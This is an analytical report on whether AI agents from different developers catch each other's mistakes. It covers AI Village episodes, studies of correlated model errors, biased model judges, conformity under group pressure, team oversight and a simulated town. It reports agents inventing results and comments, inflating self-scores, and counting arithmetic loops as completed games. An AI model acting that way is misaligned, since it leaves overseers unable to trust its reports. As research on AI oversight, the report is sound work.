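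The rules of the saboteur game explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 was looking for a culprit, but not why it chose GPT-5 or kept trying until a pattern appeared. In the other two episodes, nobody had told the agents to expect deceit, but both were keeping a running count. Sonnet 4.5's count had reached four false completions that day, and GLM-5.2's had reached fifty-eight instances of a pattern. An agent that already has a numbered category can add an odd event to it without considering other explanations, and each wrong entry makes the next one look more likely.

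Mixed-up identities started the November episode, and a related problem caused the one in August. Both times, Opus 4.5 came across its own earlier actions, didn't remember them, and adopted an explanation that was current in the chat. In November, Sonnet 4.5 had just announced a hallucination, so Opus 4.5 decided that it had imagined its own reply. In August, GLM-5.2 had just announced a manipulation campaign, so Opus 4.5 decided that somebody else had written its message. Each time, it could have opened a page with timestamped evidence of what it had done.

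Having agents from several developers in the chat didn't help in any of these cases. Models from four companies voted GPT-5 out, and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, endorsed a Claude agent's mistake. In November the OpenAI and Google agents could read both Claudes' messages, but no account describes any of them asking Sonnet 4.5 whose blog it had searched. People outside the Village corrected the errors about the blog comment and the supposed impersonation. GPT-5's case needed no outside intervention because the rules required every agent to reveal its role before the day ended. That safeguard still depended on accurate dice rolls, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had accused GPT-5, had hallucinated one of its own.

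## Did newer and more capable agents check each other better?

Many of the mistakes described so far came from models released in 2025, and AI Digest's staff think the models improved a lot within that year. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that the early agents often made things up, got stuck or lost focus within minutes or hours, while the late ones tended to be more truthful and to stay on task longer. Comparing models from the same company, she writes that o3 regularly abandoned its goals for spreadsheets and invented a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent days convinced that it was trapped, while Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 chess matches in a tournament to Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, also to Sonnet's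 8.

The comparisons make the newer models look somewhat better than they are. AI Digest's timeline shows GPT-5.1 arriving in mid-November, so its successor, GPT-5.2, had at most seven weeks in the Village before the end of 2025, while o3 had been there for seven months. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 reported an earthquake that never happened. The Claude figures measure speed, not honesty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both new in autumn 2025, sent many of the emails with false claims about Heifer. Tekofsky herself cautions that the Village has one copy of each model with one memory file, so a habit may come from what an agent happened to write down rather than from the model.

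Even if the later models did fabricate less, they may have been no better at catching each other's fabrications. Suppose, hypothetically, that one group of agents posts 50 false claims in a month and catches ten, while a newer group posts ten and catches two. The newer group leaves eight false claims uncaught instead of 40, but both groups catch one in five. Tekofsky's evidence is about the number of false claims, and no catch rate has been published, so the evidence on checking has to come from individual goals, one of which the agents have pursued twice.

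### The same fundraiser a year later

In April 2026, around the Village's first anniversary, the agents again raised money for charity. According to the AI Village newsletter, AI Digest tried to run the best current models for about as many hours as the year before.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
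| Agents at the end | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 |
| Viewers in the group chat | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited messages to people | Allowed | Forbidden at first, then with staff approval |

The sums are weak evidence about the models. The newsletter's main explanation is that fewer people followed along, partly because viewers could no longer join the chat and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer new. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025.

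The 2026 agents shared a more informative mistake. They believed the Village had raised $232 the year before, and they celebrated beating that total. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that Binksmith corrected them on Day 378, 14 April. One of the agents then told Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 that the figure had come from "Sonnet's page", probably a donation page left over from 2025. The $232 doesn't match either charity's final total for 2025 ($1,481 and $503), so the agents had apparently found a real page and misjudged what it counted.

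Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked on this campaign, and AI Digest doesn't describe any of them questioning the benchmark. The right figure was on AI Digest's public timeline, and GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history during the campaign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in AI Digest's summary that the agents held the false belief for weeks. That is probably too long, since their previous goal had ended only eleven days before the correction.

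The agents were far more careful about their current total. Kozobarich writes that they worried people would not trust a campaign run by AIs, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". The rails were the official donation links and public receipts, which donors could check without trusting any agent. On Day 371, on the Effective Altruism Forum's site for bots, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced a "confirmed" $115 from three supporters and linked to a file that other agents' software could read. Two days later, AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* gave readers live links to two donation platforms so that they could check the new total, including that the second platform had received nothing. The agents were still comparing this total with the wrong number.

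Kozobarich thinks the agents put more effort into this proof than into reaching donors. She grants that outreach was harder for them because they couldn't write to strangers and hesitated to open social media accounts. The newsletter supports her view that effort went elsewhere. It reports that most of the promotion was aimed at other AIs, and that Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site for agents. It is less clear whether spending less effort on proof would have brought in more money, since the agents had few ways of reaching people.

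The campaign's most effective checker was a human supporter called Minuteandone, who noticed that links under the agents' videos were cut off, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel when it had assumed it couldn't, and complained that the thank-you letter generator felt like lying because no agent had written the letters. The agents fixed each fault quickly, but AI Digest doesn't credit any of them with finding one first. Opus 4.7 did retract several of its own claims, three of them in four days and all for the same kind of error. Apart from such self-corrections, the catches on record during the fundraiser came from people in both years.

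The other agents could not see one distortion in the campaign. Memory consolidation turned Gemini 3.1 Pro's private note about circular conversations into a long list of threads it must avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". AI Digest's staff traced the idea by reading the memory file from before the consolidation. The newsletter mentions no challenge from another agent, and it is hard to see how one could have arisen, since avoiding those threads was sensible whatever Gemini's reason.

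### Two rooms, one game

The 2026 agents did better when they could run the same test. In the week of 16 March, after the saboteur game ended, AI Digest split them into two rooms, #best and #rest, and had each room improve its own copy of the role-playing game. According to AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, in #rest, kept reporting faults that would have made the game unplayable. Other agents tried the game on their own machines, found that it worked, and suggested reloading the page. On the first day, Gemini said character creation was "impossible", then told the group 14 minutes later that the problem was only on its own computer.

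Six months earlier, similar reports from Gemini had helped convince several agents that the whole platform was broken. The contrast is the best evidence in the Village that the group had become harder to mislead, but the staff deserve some of the credit, because Tekofsky's opening message had asked the agents to work out whether each bug was in the game or was a user's error, "on your own part or on the part of one of the other agents". Most of the agents, though not the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2, could also open the same game in a browser, whereas the 2025 complaints had been about each agent's own computer.

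By the end of that week, #best had 3,972 passing tests and #rest had 3,955. AI Digest doesn't report that either room was better at finding faults. Binksmith personally tested the game and gave 37 items of feedback. Sonnet 4.6 said the agents "were all better at catching what was broken than why it felt unsatisfying".

The difference between the rooms looked larger in June, when they had different goals. From 15 June, the agents in #best built a website of first-aid guides. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, proposed publishing Spanish, French and Hindi versions to reach 2.4 billion people. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, checked the files and found that each "translation" was the English text with a language tag in front, and the group did not publish them. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) describes the same week in #rest, where the goal was to beat as many games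 as possible. Agents there wrote programs that solved arithmetic problems in a loop and counted each answer as a completed game. Sonnet 4.6 counted more than two million. Binksmith stopped this by pointing out that arithmetic isn't a video game, and AI Digest mentions no agent that had objected before then.

The March week, when the rooms had the same job, is the fairer comparison, and it shows no clear difference in checking. The more capable room appeared to check better when the jobs differed, but the jobs themselves could explain that. An agent in #rest had little reason to challenge a loophole that it was using too, and medical advice calls for more care than a contest.

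The following week, AI Digest put all the agents in one room to play hard games without writing code. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that several agents again blamed the software for their own input errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 thought a syntax bug was making its shots fail in the cave game Hunt the Wumpus, but it had been naming the wrong rooms. There is no record of anyone pointing this out to it.

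### Three answers to one coat hanger

About 15 people came to meet the agents from #best at the public event in San Francisco on 13 June. Claude Fable 5 was missing because Anthropic had suspended access to it under a US export control directive, and Kimi K2.6 repeatedly stopped responding. When a visitor named Toshi held up the coat hanger, the other three agents answered. Gemini 3.5 Flash mistook it for a knife, GPT-5.5 for cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 for a blank white rectangle.

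The three agents almost certainly made their mistakes independently, since they were answering in a shared chat room and none repeated an earlier answer. In one respect, this is a good sign for using models from different developers, because three agents that all said "knife" would have been more convincing and just as wrong. But the disagreement was useful only if someone acted on it, and there is no record of any agent doing so. Opus 4.8 later joked to the room that "the agents confidently called a coat hanger a knife", although only Gemini had done so.

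AI Digest's account is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't there. In AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the staff warn that the model that writes such summaries doesn't see inside the agents' computer sessions. It does see the chat, where the agents typed the lines that a voice then read aloud, so the three answers are probably right. What each agent had on its screen is less certain. One of them wrote afterwards that they had been "narrating into a keyhole", and the description of a white rectangle may have been accurate for a poor image.

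### Reading the code and running it

Mutual review became routine in the second half of 2026. For the period from 6 July to 6 November, AI Digest gave each of 22 agents a separate goal. Claude Opus 5 spent most of that time looking for counterexamples to published conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It disproved about 480 and published programs with its results so that others could check them. Agents from several companies downloaded the programs, reran them and compared hashes of the output. According to AI Digest, the practice spread to every new agent.

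Rerunning a program shows that it gives the same result twice, but a program with a wrong assumption will give the same wrong result on every machine. In late October four agents ran Opus 5's program for a result on one type of graph and found no errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the code and saw that a statement Opus 5 had presented as true in both directions was true in only one. Opus 5 concluded that two agents reading its code had found two defects "that four agents running it did not".

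A few days later, another OpenAI agent, GPT-6.1 Terra, disproved Opus 5's claim that a certain tie was exact with a counterexample, a ring of four points. Opus 5's own search had started at five points, so it had skipped the only graph that would have exposed the mistake, and rerunning it would have produced the same wrong result. By then Opus 5 had begun to label reruns "determinism checks, not independent verification".

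Agents caught these mistakes in the work of other developers' agents, and did so quickly. On the last day, Terra noticed within two minutes that one of Opus 5's scripts never checked whether the program it relied on had finished properly, and Opus 5 fixed this in under three more minutes. Review between agents from the same developer also worked. Terra reread a scanned document for GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, and showed that a $90 discrepancy in Sol's historical research came from two misread digits.

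False claims were harder to catch when they came without a program. In September, Opus 4.8 found that seven comments DeepSeek-V3.2 had reported posting to software maintainers on GitHub did not exist. DeepSeek's command-line tool had broken without warning, and the agent had made up the results. DeepSeek then cut the score it had given itself from 98.2 to about 30. Yet in November it was still inventing scores, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had joined only in September, was citing results that didn't exist yet. GLM-5.2 endorsed the imaginary impersonator in the same four months.

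The newest models did much of the best checking in this period, which suggests that capability matters. It can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both models from 2025, had already countered DeepSeek's inflated campaign. Changes in the agents' setup and working methods matter too. For its paper on the Village, Claude Fable 5.1 went through 350,000 logged events and found that agents had gradually moved from clicking on screens to typing commands, which leave a record that others can inspect. It also found that one edit to the agents' standing prompt had raised their use of a type of comment in commands from 0% to 78% in three days, while 1,574 automated chat reminders had produced no lasting change. This supports AI Digest's advice that researchers read its log of scaffold changes before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

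Fable 5.1 also had Kimi K3, a model from another developer, independently rate a sample of agents' claims against the logs. The two agreed well (a kappa of about 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and they found no claim that the logs contradicted. AI Digest doesn't say how many claims were in the sample. The result also seems inconsistent with the GitHub comments that DeepSeek-V3.2 invented that same month.

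On 9 November Fable 5.1 started a ledger of about 110 corrections. It checked what other agents had written in their reflections, for example by searching a novel for passages that turned out not to be in it. Some of the errors were its own, including several it had made while correcting somebody else. It then criticised itself for posting "110 rows" as if the number were a result, which is close to Kozobarich's complaint about the fundraiser. Later that month the agents were building a shared map of AI agents on the internet, and review had become a step in the procedure. Fable 5.1's notes for 24 November show that it held back a finished contribution until Grok, from xAI, had reviewed it and the agent in charge had approved it.

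## Do controlled comparisons show that mixing developers helps agents catch errors?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI agents found mistakes in Claude Opus 5's graph programs by reading the code. AI Digest doesn't say whether another Claude model read the same code, so the episode doesn't show whether the readers' developer mattered. A controlled test would have to give the same work to checkers from the developer of the model that produced it and to checkers from another developer, then count how many mistakes each catches and how many true statements each wrongly disputes. Several published experiments do part of this.

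The argument for mixing developers is that each company chooses its own training data and its own rules about what to reward, so a bad habit in one company's models may be absent from another's. In the 2025 poverty campaign, the Claude agents invented endorsements while Gemini 2.5 Pro's few emails were truthful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how alike agents can be when they share a model. When 30 such agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that had picked similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic concludes that a bad decision by one agent is likely to be a bad decision by many. It expects more variety in real deployments, partly because the agents won't all be Claudes, but it tested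 only Claude models.

The argument against mixing is that the companies train their models in similar ways. They use much of the same public text, so a common online misconception can end up in every model. They also all train their models to be agreeable, which may make an agent reluctant to contradict a colleague from any company. In a shared chat, the agents also all read the same false claim. Reid and colleagues called a mixed group only a limited barrier, because o3's list of 93 contacts had spread to agents from other companies. Different training might give a checker the knowledge to spot a mistake, but the checker still has to look at the work, object and persuade the others.

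### The Village with one agent, or without the chat

AI Digest has run two partial controls. In a few experiments, Tekofsky reports, a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals and was typically "similarly effective to the whole village". If the agents in the group had been catching many of each other's mistakes without losing much time, the group should have done better than one agent. Either catching mistakes helped little, or the time agents lost to one another's false claims cancelled out the benefit.

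The result measures what the agents achieved, not how often they were wrong. A lone agent could raise as much money as the group while putting just as many falsehoods in its emails. Going from a group to one agent also reduces both the number of agents and the number of developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mixing developers. A test of that could compare four Claude agents with four agents from different companies. Tekofsky gives no figures and doesn't say which goals or models the solo runs used.

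Anthropic's version of this comparison also came out roughly even. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group used about four times as much text, and roughly half its finds were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same amount of text per flaw. The agents in the group reviewed one another's findings, but Anthropic doesn't report how many mistakes the reviews caught.

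AI Digest's other control repeated the Village's contest to beat as many games as possible with the same group, but didn't let agents share information in the chat. In the original contest, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and ended up with higher totals than they would have had alone. Without the shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on. The chat helped because agents readily acted on what others reported, and these reports were useful. They spread o3's mailing list for the same reason. Cutting off the chat would have stopped both the list and the useful tips, and the experiment doesn't show whether a different mix of developers would have told them apart.

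### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

The largest measurements of shared mistakes come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picking among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared mistakes, against 13% by chance.

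Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of this agreement depended on the company. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was nearly seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added almost eight more. In a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, sharing a company had no clear effect.

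Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions that both missed. A company name can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

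Some of the agreement reflects bad questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested missed the same 160 of the about 12,000 questions in a test called MMLU-Pro. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper traces some of this to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, models that agree on a "wrong" answer may be right. The 160 questions are only slightly over 1% of the test, so they probably explain little of the overall agreement, though some questions that most but not all of the models missed may also be faulty.

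These rates don't directly measure how many mistakes a checker would catch. In a made-up example, another model gets 100 questions wrong, and the checker would get 40 of them wrong too. If it gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40, it will endorse 24 of the mistakes, and at 62% it will endorse about 25. Choosing a checker from another company would then catch about one more mistake in a hundred. The real benefit could be larger, because models from different companies may also get different questions wrong, which these rates don't capture.

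We can also learn little from exam results about many of the Village's mistakes. No model learned in training whether o3 had a mailing list or whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had sent its emails. Two models with entirely different knowledge can both be wrong about such claims because neither has checked.

### When one model grades another's answers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families mark other models' answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. This is closer to measuring whether models catch mistakes than counting shared errors is, because a judge that passes a wrong answer has missed a mistake.

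Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether judges were kinder to models that resembled them. They measured resemblance by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would agree about 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. Goel and colleagues' full version of κ uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

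The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation exists because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges also favored models from other families that made mistakes similar to their own.

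This is the best evidence here for using a checker that differs from the model it checks, but Goel and colleagues' scores don't separate two ways a judge can favor a model. If two models are equally accurate, a judge can score one higher by accepting more of its wrong answers or by rejecting fewer of its right ones. A judge less similar to the model may therefore catch more mistakes, or it may just dispute more right answers, as the accusers in the Village did.

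Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, in some cases by a lot when they came from its own company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake itself. A weaker checker from another company will therefore flag some true statements as mistakes.

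Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, in line with Kim and colleagues' result for accurate models. Both studies used models that are now old, and the largest judge had 72 billion parameters. If the trend has continued, the newest models from different companies may catch fewer of each other's mistakes on factual questions than the 2025 models did. The errors caught in Opus 5's graph programs don't contradict this, since finding most of them depended on carefully reading the available code.

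### Holding out against a group that is wrong

A checker that knows the right answer may still abandon it under pressure. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, the "Mandela effect" experiment that Kozobarich points to. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which other participants, scripted by a GPT model, argued for a particular wrong answer. The researchers counted how many questions each model got right alone but wrong after the discussion.

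In some runs the model answered right after the discussion. In others it first wrote a short summary of the discussion and answered from that, much as a Village agent does after memory consolidation. The table gives results for nine of the models when the other participants had no special roles.

| Model | Right answers abandoned straight away | Right answers abandoned after summarising |
|---|---|---|
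| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 48% |

The models differ enough to matter when choosing a checker, but the differences don't follow company lines very well. In the straight-away test, the two Claude models are further apart than Claude 3.5 Haiku is from any of the Google or OpenAI models. A group from several companies would probably include at least one stubborn agent, but so might a carefully chosen group from one company.

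When the other participants played roles, such as an expert or a doubter who later agrees, most models gave in more often. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 abandoned 31% of its right answers immediately in this version but only 1.7% after summarising, which they take as a sign that it corrects itself. The 1.7% figure is doubtful. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong when it was alone, so losing 1.7% of its right answers would raise its error rate to at most about 19%, but Xu and colleagues give its error rate in that condition as 39%. The figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 conflict in the same way. The table's figures for groups without roles don't have this problem.

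Xu and colleagues also tried to train a small Llama model out of this weakness. After training only to resist false stories, the model switched away from answers it had got right alone 38.5% of the time when the other participants argued for the correct answer. Adding examples where the group was right reduced this to 1.1%, while the model gave in to false stories 21.5% of the time, down from 99.5% before training.

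These results measure whether an agent keeps its own view, but a model can choose the right answer without pointing out anyone else's mistake. The experiment also can't show whether a model gives in more easily to its own developer's models than to another's, because GPT generated the other participants' lines whichever model was answering.

Anthropic ran two related tests on its own models. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't told that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could work out who was lying by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

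In the other test, each agent in a group of four had some facts that all four shared and some that only it had. The shared facts pointed to the wrong choice, and the private facts pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups of the other Claude models chose correctly in 17% to 36%, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that is the only one to spot a mistake is in a similar position to the agent with the decisive fact. If other companies' models behave like most of these, a checker from another company could notice a mistake and still fail to persuade the group.

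Anthropic points out that a less trusting agent will do better on the test with the lying scout but worse on the one where a lone colleague is right. Xu and colleagues' contrary Llama model had much the same trouble.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, shows that agents can also agree too easily when they are right. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trick a handful of agents that had their own email accounts and computers. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher emailed them, pretending to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's account on the chat service Discord. Both agents recognised the email as a trick. They then checked by messaging Andy's Discord account, the one the impostor had supposedly taken over, and accepted the answer "I am still me". One agent praised the other for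 also catching the trick, calling it "good redundancy". If the account really had been taken over, the same check would have fooled them both.

The shared model was not to blame, since a Kimi agent that asked the same Discord account would have got the same worthless confirmation. Doug also caught a mistake by Mira, though both ran on the same model. When a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later compared notes, and this difference was enough for Doug to warn Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira agreed to refuse in future, though Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new rule in its memory files.

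### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs. Each team ran entirely on one of five Claude models, so none mixed developers or even models, which Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The study still shows what agents in a group overlook when they all come from one model family, and what fixes it.

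In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Each team had eight programmers and a manager who split the work into eight parts. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times per model.

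With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the order was reversed, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model does on one task evidently doesn't predict how a team of its copies will do on another.

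Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and mark whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was failing to detect sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged across models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, and it shrank to four once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. This is consistent with each agent leaving the complete program to the others, although the statistics alone can't prove it, and the pattern was much weaker for the news recommender. Sonnet also knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its marks, though it had to support each one with a quotation.

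Letting the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow programmers or the manager. Reminding the reviewers to think about safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat, but only with some models. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements beforehand.

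The safety lead ran on the same model as everyone else, so the team could catch these problems without another developer's help once someone had the job of looking for them. It's unclear whether outside reviewers would have caught more, but a GPT or Gemini agent assigned one eighth of the program might well have checked only that part too. In 2025, testers from both Anthropic and Google missed that the survey had no conditions.

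### A town with four companies' models

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, compared a mixed group with groups from single developers. They built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each for 15 days. Four of the towns ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on all four models. The agents had jobs, voted on laws and had to earn credits to keep their energy up, or they died. They had tools for punching, stealing and arson, but the rules forbade using them.

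| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Survivors in its own town | Rule-breaking share of actions, own town | Rule-breaking share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mixed population may avoid both the best and the worst outcomes, but averaging the models' separate results would also give an outcome in between. If each agent had fared as its model did in its own town, five would have survived (two Claude and three Gemini).

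Agents did behave differently when they lived with other companies' models. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town. Kade, a Claude agent, never broke them in the all-Claude town, but in the mixed one it threatened a Gemini agent that had burned down its home twice, and then stole from that agent twice. So tests on groups of one model may not predict how that model will check others, or give in to them, in a mixed group. These results come from one representative run per town, with cheaper models than the companies' best. Akkil and colleagues say that repeat runs were broadly similar but the numbers differed.

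One by-product of the study bears more directly on catching mistakes than its survival and rule-breaking results do. Akkil and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions in the five towns and flag attempts to deceive. They then compared its flags with the credit ledger and the logs, setting aside 11 flags on experiments that the agents had openly declared. Of the remaining flags that the records could settle, 39 were right and 14 were wrong, so about one in four was false. Some of the agents it accused of making up a theft or a fire had truthfully reported a real one. The all-Gemini town produced too few flags to show whether the checker was better or worse at judging its own family, and nobody knows how many lies it missed.

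The mixed town also had a case similar to the Village's missing mailing list. Its agents proposed creating a newcomer called Lux v1.07, and the software that administered the town marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. For several days the survivors prepared a welcome protocol and rules for an archive, and two of them published a letter to Lux. Every agent's prompt listed the town's residents, so any of them could have seen that Lux was not there. Akkil and colleagues don't describe any agent pointing this out.

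The belief was more reasonable than the one about the 93 contacts, because an official record listed the proposal as passed and the agents were waiting for someone to arrive. But the audit also counted one claim about Lux as a fabrication. Kade and Lovely, both Claudes, wrote the letter, which described growing from three agents to four. They were probably two of the three survivors, so most of the town's mix of agents had died by the time it needed someone to question whether Lux existed.

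## How far do the anecdotes support conclusions, and what could be counted instead?

Tekofsky of AI Digest writes that the Village provides "existence proofs of agent behavior, not controlled measurements". An existence proof needs only one example to show that something is possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's check of the vote totals shows that an agent can catch a mistake by another company's agent, and the 93 contacts show that a fabrication can spread through agents from three companies. Neither case shows how often such things happen, and Tekofsky warns that other runs might turn out entirely differently.

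One example can also refute a sweeping claim. By June 2025, agents from different companies had fallen for the same fabrication, so it is false that this never happens. But the claim that a checker from another company is more likely to catch a mistake than one from the same company compares two rates. Anecdotes can't settle it unless we know why people reported those and not others.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

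The Village has only one copy of nearly every model, so all its evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from one agent and its notes. During the merchandise contest, that agent recorded its misclicks as system bugs, which led it to expect a bug the next time it misclicked. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have done the same, but the answer is unknown.

Two tests offer some evidence that o3's inventions came from the model and not from its notes. In the first, AI Digest gave o3 an empty memory file and asked it to open a Twitter account. When o3 got stuck, it proposed an invented name and password. In the second, agents with fresh memories had to make a personal website, and o3 made up a person called Alex Doe to put on it. Tekofsky reports that no other agent had this habit, though she gives no counts.

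An agent's notes also make its later behaviour depend on its earlier behaviour. When the agents' goal was to fine-tune a model to lead them, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at once and expanded it. According to AI Village, Opus 4.7's memory seemed to have primed it to seek consensus. Ten more failures to object would not be ten independent pieces of evidence about Anthropic's models, because Opus 4.7's prompt would have contained much the same notes each time.

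Binksmith says that the staff can surface only a fraction of what happens and that there is a great deal they don't notice. They write about what catches their attention, which is more likely to be a false belief that sends four agents on a four-day search than a correction that takes two minutes. AI Digest's profile of DeepSeek-V3.2 mentions several small corrections, each in a sentence or two. DeepSeek wrote that letters from an outside agent had continued past the end of the period it was measuring, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.5 checked and found that the letters fell within it. GPT-5.1, GLM-5.2 and an OpenAI model called Luna repeatedly warned DeepSeek that scoring its relationships would turn them into something like a sales database. All five of these agents came from other developers. Dozens of other agents also have profiles.

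Hindsight also weakens the anecdotes as evidence. After OpenAI reported in August 2026 on an incident involving its research agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, AI Village's staff matched most of OpenAI's findings with similar episodes from the Village. They admit that they had the benefit of hindsight and chose the observations that fitted. With well over a year of material to choose from, somebody looking for the opposite pattern could probably have found examples too.

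Impressions of whole developer families have shifted in the same way. Tekofsky thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most truthful agent until she read its emails. She then chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had sent seven emails. By the following August, AI Village was writing that "Geminis will casually make up data". That may refer mainly to newer Gemini models, in which case the models differ too much to be described as one family.

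AI Digest's daily summaries can't fill the gap, because the model that writes them isn't shown the computer sessions. If an agent opens a shared form, finds a mistake and fixes it without comment, the summary will leave out the catch. It will include any catch that an agent announces, even if the claim is false.

Comparing periods is also difficult because the Village's setup and its agents changed. If agents began to challenge one another more often in some month, a prompt edit could be the reason. AI Digest hasn't published the Village's code, so researchers have to rely on its log of scaffold changes. Because o3 made many false statements, a fall in uncaught errors after its removal wouldn't show that the remaining agents had become better at checking.

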